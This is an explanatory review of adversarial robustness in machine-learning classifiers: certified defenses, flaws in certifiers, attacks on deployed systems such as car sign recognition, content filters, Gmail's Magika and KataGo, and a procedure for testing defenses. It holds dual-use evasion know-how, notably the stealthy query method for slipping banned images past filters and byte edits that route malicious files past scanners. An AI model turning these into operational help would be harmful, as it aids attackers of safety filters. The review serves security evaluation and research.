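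A large gap between the scores guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in ℓ2 distance can eliminate it. A network with L = 1 has a gap of only 0.34, but its certified radius is 0.24.

The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' limits. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the bound is 2²⁰, about a million, and every certificate is practically zero. Designers therefore build layers that can't enlarge a change, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. They also train with a loss that rewards large gaps between scores.

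*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for such networks at most of the radii tested. Its design replaces convolutions with shifts of the image between orthogonal layers. The table compares it with BRONet, a 2025 convolutional design, and with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed convolutional network.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | ℓ2 radius |
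|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, with synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, with synthetic images | 68 million | 87.2% | 54.5% | 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 |
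| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | 26 million | 57% | 37% | 1 |

On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by half a point, with 23 times as many weights but without the synthetic images. So convolutional networks are still close to the best certified results at small radii. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

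The last two rows are more surprising because Cohen and colleagues' much smaller network from 2019 has a certified accuracy about 15 points higher than Hu and colleagues' network at a radius of 1. The 2019 result comes from 500 test images, so its standard error is about two points, too small to explain the gap. Hu and colleagues compare their ImageNet results only with other Lipschitz-bounded networks.

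Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be false. They consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and say that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. But when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, lowering the permitted error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% shrinks the certified radius only from about 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The computation needed to smooth each image is the stronger objection.

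All these radii are small. On a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change 1,296 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each, or one value by 36 levels. To cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42) is far below the 84.86% accuracy that Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network has under AutoAttack at 0.5. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from weaker networks and how much from proofs that fail on images where the network is robust.

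### Certificates against patches

An attacker who uses a sticker can change a small region completely but nothing outside it. A patch covering 2% of a 224×224 image contains about 3,000 values, and changing each by the full range gives an ℓ2 distance of about 55, far more than any of the certificates above covers.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, covers parts of the image instead. The developer chooses a set of masks so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size lies, at least one mask hides it completely. The method then works as follows:

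1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every other mask to it in turn. If one of these minority answers stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If none does, return the majority answer from step 1.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. If it does and an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, because only clean pixels remain visible. A mask that gives a wrong answer fails in step 2, because adding the hiding mask restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the hiding mask still gives it with every second mask added in step 2. The method therefore returns the correct answer whatever the attacker draws on the patch.

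With 36 masks, the developer has to check 36 single masks and 630 pairs for each image. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than assumed, or if the attacker uses two patches when the masks allow for one. A sticker covers more of the image as the camera gets closer, so it can exceed the assumed size. The method needs a network that can recognise objects with large parts hidden, so a small object that fits behind one mask may never get a certificate.

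### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

Proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In ordinary use, rounding matters mostly for images that barely pass the test, and a developer can require a small safety margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a worse case, in which an attacker submits a network for certification. The attacker can choose its weights or design to make rounding errors large enough that the certifier gives a wrong result. The paper shows that this works against CROWN, the tighter of the two methods behind CROWN-IBP.

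*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that randomized smoothing is also vulnerable to rounding attacks. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each calculated number. The researchers demonstrated this only for linear models and exact certification methods. They knew of no certified system in deployment at the time, so these were weaknesses in research code rather than in products.

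A certificate can also be false if the program underestimates the Lipschitz constant. The power method, a common way to estimate it, approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early gets a value that is too small. If the program uses 1.0 when the true constant is 1.25, every certified radius is 25% too large. A method that approaches the true value from above avoids this problem.

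Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the published code of GloRo, a Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved properties of the program itself. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training, so its guarantee also depends on rounding there. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses the problem of certifying what a computer actually calculates.

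It is still worth attacking a certified network, because one adversarial example inside a certified radius exposes a bug or a false assumption.

### Does certification imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security" that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their argument has five main premises, some stronger than others.

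**A certificate shows that changes to an image within a certified radius won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong.** A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a certificate for every image. An attacker can also move an image beyond its certified radius and well into another class, where the altered image gets its own certificate. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input.

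This is true, but a proof of robustness still has two uses. First, it can help evaluate a classifier. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images, so the always-"cat" classifier would score badly. Second, it can rule out a successful attack when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose that limit is at most 0.5 and an incoming picture has a certified radius of 0.6. The unaltered picture lies within 0.5 of the incoming one and must get the same answer, so the attack has not changed the classifier's output. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but a deployed system can rarely enforce one.

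**Certificates can help an attacker.** An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it, which shortens the search for an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would help against a black-box attacker, but one who has the weights can calculate the certificates anyway. In either case, no attack can succeed inside a valid radius.

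**Attackers can use changes that the certificate doesn't cover.** Cullen and colleagues derive the general form of the conversion used above for CIFAR-10: an ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ budget smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of values in the image. They add that many certified radii are too small to rule out even invisible changes. Rotations and shifts usually fall outside both the ℓ2 radius and the ℓ∞ budget. Adversarially trained networks have the same weaknesses, and the limits of a certificate are at least known exactly. But these weaknesses mean that an ℓ2 certificate does not show protection from attackers in general.

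**Developers can't easily tell which certificate suits their system.** Papers seldom compare the memory and time that different methods need. The annual competition VNN-COMP compares interval-style verifiers on shared hardware, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may not carry over to other images, and research code is far from ready for production. This obstacle counts against using certificates now, but not against the idea of certification, because more testing and engineering could remove it.

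**The word "guarantee" may make people careless.** An organisation that believes its network is proven safe may neglect other protections. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that partial protection may seem better than none, but they think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They draw on experience with differential privacy, where a mathematical guarantee about personal data can become advertising, and give no evidence about how users of certified networks behave. A study of such users could show whether certificates make organisations less careful.

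## Do more robust networks stop attacks on deployed systems?

Any single small change to an image is less likely to fool a more robust network, but this rarely stops an attacker who can try several images or make larger changes. Where deployed systems have resisted published attacks, other parts, such as a car's memory of signs or a secret key, may have mattered more than the network's robustness.

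### From a benchmark score to an attacker's chances

The network that RobustBench ranked first in April 2026 classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 73.71% under attack. The share of its correct answers that an attacker can flip is therefore

(93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68 ≈ 21%.

An attacker who needs only one success can try another image if the first fails. The chance that at least one of n images works is 1 − (73.71/93.68)ⁿ, or about 91% for ten images. The table compares this network with two others on the leaderboard.

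| Images the attacker can try | Ordinary training | Mądry and colleagues' network, 2017 | Top-ranked network, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 49% | 21% |
| 3 | 100% | 87% | 51% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |

Seven years of progress have raised the average number of images an attacker needs from two to just under five. To keep the attacker's chance of success with ten images below 10%, a network would have to withstand the attack on about 99% of the images it classifies correctly.

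These figures apply to an attacker who has the weights, can set every pixel value exactly and keeps each change within 8/255. With a private copy of the network, the attacker can test all ten images offline, so the defender sees only the one that works. The figures also count any wrong answer as a success, so an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would succeed less often. A stronger attack than AutoAttack would raise the success rate.

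The calculation also assumes that the images are independent random draws from the test set. Ten crops of the same photograph are not independent, because a network that withstands the attack on one crop will often withstand it on the others. If all ten always had the same outcome, the attacker's chance would stay at 21%. Someone who wants to get one particular banned picture past a filter has a chance closer to that figure, while a spammer who can use any of a hundred unrelated pictures is almost certain to succeed.

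### Small budgets and real attackers

Few attackers have any reason to limit pixel changes to 8/255. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) concluded that limiting attackers to small perturbations is much harder to justify on security grounds than other possible rules. It recommended that researchers who claim to improve security model the threat they want to stop, and suggested presenting other work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

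In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

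This sample could easily have missed a good gradient attack. It contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker had pushed a page well past the boundary, the detector would have confidently classified it as harmless, and no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients, though no one can prove it yet.

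Later papers have repeated the argument without adding much field data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders on computer networks, cites the same lack of evidence. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and do better with changes that need no knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It objects, among other things, that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice and that some would not have given a real attacker anything useful.

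The best reply is the earlier inference that a network which fails at 8/255 will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. Anyone who can make larger changes can usually make small ones too, and extra options can't lower their best chance of success. This argument may hold for an attacker who uploads a file to a filter whose weights are public, but it doesn't hold for one who has only a printed sign and can't see inside the network.

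Poor robust accuracy is a reason to distrust a network that faces a well-informed attacker. Good robust accuracy is not a reason to trust it, because a network that passes the test at 8/255 may still fail against a rotation, a patch or a change measured in another norm. Small changes do matter in some real settings. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial images altered using public models can also mislead commercial AI systems that interpret both pictures and text.

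### Printed signs and commercial cars

In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object in front of the camera instead of the image file, usually by printing a patch and sticking it on the object. The patch has to work from different distances and in different light. Training against changes of 8/255 gives little reason to expect protection from a patch, and the certificates described earlier hold only up to an assumed patch size.

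*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues checked how widely such attacks work by trying to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from four recent car models made by leading brands.

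The team used three published attacks that had already fooled models other than the ones they were designed on. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with the inventors' help. They designed the stickers on two public object detectors and then tested them on the cars, which makes these transfer attacks. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one kind each, which gave five pairs of car and sign and, with three attacks and two detectors, 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

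| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attacks' original success rates poorly predicted their results on the road. The attack with the highest rate failed every time, while the one with the lowest rate hid a stop sign on all three drives. Both successful combinations affected stop-sign recognition in the same car.

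The 6.67% is an average over the combinations the team chose to test, not an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who knows which car is vulnerable would choose that car and the sticker that works on it. Three failed drives also prove little by themselves, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a major reason for the failures is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to fool the network at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden throughout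 only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time.

The team recalculated some earlier results on this basis. Reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the detector's weights. But this kind of memory makes it easier to plant a fake sign, because a single false detection is enough. If the fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the network at each of ten moments, the car will record it in 65% of cases.

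Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed did remember them. The manufacturers keep their networks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the resistant cars had more robust networks or just different ones from the detectors used to design the stickers. The team did not design a new attack for any of the cars, so these results show only how well existing attacks work on them.

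Their claim that the tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is also too strong. The figure counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested cars from only four of them and assumed that one model represents its whole brand.

### The price of failed attempts

Many attackers of online filters have no copy of the network, so they have to learn from its outputs. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. They alter a banned picture until the filter accepts it, then move the altered version step by step back towards the original, checking that the filter still accepts it.

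Researchers had long measured the cost of such attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this misses the main cost. A website barely notices a harmless upload, but it may suspend an account that uploads something its filter flags as banned. They therefore proposed

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

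where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks did badly by this measure. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the RayS attack needed a median of 328 queries to get its change to the image down to 8/255. The network put 244 of those queries in the class the attacker wanted to avoid, so they would have been flagged. HopSkipJump, another common attack, needed 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 would have been flagged.

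Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of queries the filter flags by changing how the attacks search for the decision boundary. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between an accepted image and the banned original. The usual method repeatedly tests the midpoint and discards half of the range. This takes about ten queries, and the filter flags roughly five of them. An attacker who instead starts at the accepted image and moves one step at a time needs up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. A compromise is to take steps of 32 until the filter flags an image, then go back one large step and continue in single steps. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

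With this change, RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8/255 on three test tasks, less than half as many as before, but two to three times as many harmless ones. The trade-off was far worse for some other attacks. A stealthy version of HopSkipJump for the ℓ2 norm cut flagged queries by less than half but needed at least 350 times as many harmless ones.

The team then attacked a commercial detector of adult images, using 200 pictures. The stealthy RayS attack needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, four times the usual limit. The ordinary version needed 2.2 times as many flagged queries. If a website closed each account after ten flagged uploads, the stealthy attacker would need eight accounts to get a typical picture through.

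*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Attacks have since become more efficient, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Monitoring therefore makes this kind of attack harder, whether or not the network is robust. It does much less against a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on another model and may submit only the finished image. Debenedetti and colleagues did not compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, so their results don't show how many extra queries an attacker would need against a robustly trained network.

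Query counts also don't measure the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker with little time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

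A single network may be only a small part of a deployed system's defenses, as in Facebook's spam filter. The filter has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, so making that network more robust would affect only the attacks that had got past the earlier layers.

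### Gmail's file-type network

Gmail is a rare case of a production system that researchers attacked and then helped to change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, a convolutional network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. Magika and some simpler tools then identify the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, Gmail may never send it to the PDF scanner.

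Google had published Magika with the same weights Gmail used, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. Magika's input is only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. The team identified bytes they could change without breaking the file, such as those in comments, and used gradients to choose which to alter. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

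The team also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own. Besides fooling Magika, they had to pick a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect and remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The demonstration shows that the whole attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Nasr and colleagues compared several defenses against an attacker who has the public version but not the private one. Retraining the network from a different random start reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes and had one substitute model. But an attacker who trained many substitutes and fooled them all at once did nearly as well as one with the real weights.

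The team tried adversarial training but dropped it. Training against changes of ten bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, tripling the number of errors, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it below 90%. Nearly every attack still succeeded when the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. However, the team generated the training examples against the public model instead of the model being trained, so standard adversarial training might have done better.

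Google's deployed defense scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block. Full encryption has many rounds and would destroy the patterns that the network needs, but a single round leaves enough of them. An attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

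The 90% success with 13 bytes and the 20% with 50 bytes are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different knowledge. Part of the improvement comes from no longer using a network whose weights are public. An attacker who obtained the new weights and the key could still succeed, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can also change more than 50 bytes, since most common formats have more than 1,000 free bytes near the start of the file, and changing enough bytes at random can fool the defended network too. The defense mainly removes the advantage that attackers gained from the published copy.

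Nasr and colleagues say that their original attacks no longer work on Gmail, but they do not report how many real attackers tried something similar before or after the change. None of the other studies described here shows that a more robust network reduced real attacks on a deployed system. Such a reduction would be hard to measure because successful evasions go undetected, so a fall in detected attacks could mean that attackers have given up or that they have become better at evading detection.

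### Three attempts to repair Go programs

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It tests whether a fix works more cleanly than a spam filter does, because anyone can check who won. Robustness should also be easy to achieve in Go, because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and robustness need not reduce ordinary playing strength.

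KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a convolutional network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. It plays better with more search, measured in "visits" per move. In earlier work, a team including several of the same researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. People can easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack, but it also worked against several other leading programs.

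*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each. The adversaries could run the defended network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients.

KataGo's developer had created the first of these defenses. From December 2022, a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. This version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defense, and it then won up to 92% of games. Their "gift" adversary exploits an unrelated weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing.

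The second defense was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but it still lost many games to the last one and to another that had not taken part in the nine rounds.

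The third defense replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer only on games against itself until it played at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

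| Defense | New adversary | KataGo's or the transformer's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, not used in the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
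| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, not used in the nine rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. None of the new adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at a comparable amount of search, and one won almost no games when KataGo searched more. The adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat, but that was still hundreds of days on a single graphics processor.

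The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would do better.

These results don't translate directly into robust accuracy on images, because a Go adversary chooses a whole series of moves and has no perturbation budget. But they show how a repair can stop a known attack and still fail against new ones. Protecting KataGo against a fixed adversary took little computation, and in the nine-round procedure, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. If a developer had tested the version trained on hand-made positions against only the original adversary, they would have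 seen that adversary's win rate fall to zero and concluded that the problem was fixed.

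## How should a claimed fix be tested?

A tester should assume that a defense does not work until serious attempts to break it have failed. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, but it leaves readers without a reason to believe it. Likewise, a weak attack leaves a claim of robustness unsupported, even if the network is robust. The tester therefore has to examine the attacks as carefully as the network.

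The procedure below starts with checks that need little computation and can expose a faulty test, and ends with the much more intensive attacks that give the final figure. Most of it comes from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, who warn readers not to follow their checklist blindly. A defense could satisfy every item and still be useless, and the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues missed some items despite being one of the strongest at the time.

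### State a claim that one attack could refute

The claim "our network is more robust" is too vague for any experiment to contradict. A testable version is that no attacker who knows everything about the network and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 can push its accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images below 70%.

Defenders should specify in the threat model whether any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. They should normally test the case where it does, because a network that resists attacks aimed at getting any wrong answer also resists attacks aimed at getting a particular one. If the claim is about security, the threat model should describe an attacker who could plausibly exist. It should not restrict the method of attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

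A defender may keep something secret from the attacker if the secret is easy to replace and the network's outputs do not reveal it. Random noise newly drawn for each image meets both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers added to the class scores fails the second, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the scores they expected from the scores they received.

### Release the code and the trained network

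Outsiders can't attack a network they don't have, and rebuilding one takes time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them. Researchers who propose a defense should therefore release the exact weights that produced their published results.

Carlini and colleagues ask for installation instructions and a single command that runs the complete defense on one image. Inventors usually write code to process thousands of images quickly, but an attacker first needs a simple, correct version. The code also provides any details of the defense that the paper leaves out.

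### Check the attack before trusting the score

The next step is to confirm that the attack behaves as any working attack would. Each check in the table follows from what the attacker is allowed to do, so a failed check means the attack needs repair, however robust the network is.

| Check | Why a working attack should pass it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy never rises as the budget grows | Every altered image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255 |
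| Accuracy reaches zero when the budget has no limit | The attacker can replace the picture with one from another class |
| Many small steps beat one large step | The attacker can correct the direction along the way |
| White-box attacks beat black-box, transfer and random attacks | Someone who has the weights can still use any method that doesn't need them |
| The attack succeeds on a similar network without the defense | Nothing is protecting that network |

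Plotting accuracy against budget covers the first two checks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a failure of the first in networks trained on voting data. As the budget grew, the results of Auto-PGD, the adaptive-step attack in AutoAttack, did not change steadily in one direction. Two other networks gave gradients of exactly zero. The networks often put all their confidence in one of two classes, and the paper traces the masking to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A modified version of the DLR loss avoided the problem. (The standard version needs at least three classes.)

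The white-box check should also hold for individual images. If random changes fool the network on an image where PGD failed, PGD missed an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. They recommend building transfer attacks on a network as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without its added layers. A strong adversarially trained network is another good source. Gradient-free attacks tend to do badly against randomized defenses, so withstanding one is weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust.

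The test proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues also belongs at this stage. The tester plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. Eleven published evaluations failed this test, and all eleven concerned defenses that could be broken. Other researchers had already broken nine of them, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search finds the planted examples too, the test is too easy to be informative.

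Defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples need two versions of this test. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both takes the detector into account.

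### Run the standard suite, then attack the parts and the whole

AutoAttack comes next because it needs no tuning and gives a figure that others can compare. The tester can stop if it reduces accuracy to nearly zero, but otherwise has to design an attack for the particular defense.

If a defense consists of an input filter, a modified network and a detector, the tester can start by attacking the network alone, then with the filter, then with the detector, and note where the attack begins to fail. For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers at one value, checking that the attack works, and then gradually restoring the randomness. If the attack fails even with the randomness switched off, something else stopped it, and the attack itself may be faulty.

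Testing the parts separately also shows which ones make a defense more robust. Several defenses described earlier included adversarial training but were less robust than adversarial training alone. One reason, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is that an added component can weaken the attack used in training, so the network has too few real adversarial examples to learn from.

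The final figure must come from attacks on the complete defense, because the detector may catch an image that fools the network.

### Increase the effort until the result settles

Raising any of three settings usually makes an attack stronger: the number of steps, the number of restarts from random points, and the number of random draws averaged at each step. The tester should double each one and check whether accuracy falls further. No single number of steps suits every defense. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that took a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

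An attack with 100 steps, 10 restarts and 20 draws needs 20,000 gradient computations per image, and doubling all three settings raises this to 160,000. A tester can save time by finding suitable settings on a few hundred images, and by attacking only the images on which no attack has yet succeeded. Even when the measured accuracy stops falling, it is only an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, as the attacks on diffusion purification showed.

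### Count the worst result for each image

Attackers can choose a different attack for each image, so the tester should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ correct(a, i)

Here n is the number of images, and correct(a, i) is 1 if the network still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correctly classified. Robust accuracy is 60% if the network misclassifies the same 40 images under both attacks, but only 20% if it misclassifies a completely different 40 under each. A table listing accuracy separately for each attack would look the same in both cases.

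When a defense is randomized, a single error among many attacks may be due only to an unlucky random draw. The tester should therefore keep the most damaging version of each image and score it on fresh draws, using the number of attempts the threat model allows.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, so robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in it. If the measured accuracy is p on n images, the 95% margin is about

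±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Images attacked | Margin near 74% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points |

Attacking only 1,000 images saves time, but the sample is too small to distinguish a robust accuracy of 74% from one of 72%. The margin of sampling error also doesn't account for weak attacks, which make the figure too high however many images are used, or for differences between training runs, since a network retrained from a different random start may have a different robust accuracy. Papers should therefore report the number of images and the spread between training runs separately.

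Comparisons are much more precise when both networks face the same images. If two networks with about 74% accuracy are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin on the difference between them is ±3.8 points, so a lead of three points could easily be luck. Now suppose that both are tested on the same 1,000 images. Network A survives on 45 images where B fails, and B survives on 15 where A fails. A again leads by three points, but the margin is now

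±1.96 · √(45 + 15 − 30²/1,000)/1,000 ≈ ±1.5 points.

Images on which both networks withstand the attack or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. The attacker still has to build new adversarial examples for each network, starting from the same original images and using the same budget and effort.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

The table orders the evidence for a defense roughly from weakest to strongest.

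| Evidence | What it makes unlikely or rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The inventors' standard tests | Failure against common attacks with fixed settings | Attacks designed for the defense, and bugs in the test |
| The inventors' adaptive attacks | The weaknesses they thought of | The weaknesses they overlooked |
| Attacks by outsiders | Many of the inventors' blind spots and coding errors | Better attacks by someone else |
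| Years of failed outside attacks | Most weaknesses that known methods can exploit | New methods, and old ones nobody tried |
| A valid proof | Every attack within the budget on the certified images, including future attacks | Other images and other kinds of change |
| Field results | The possibility that the fix makes no difference to real attackers | Attacks that go undetected, and attackers who adapt later |

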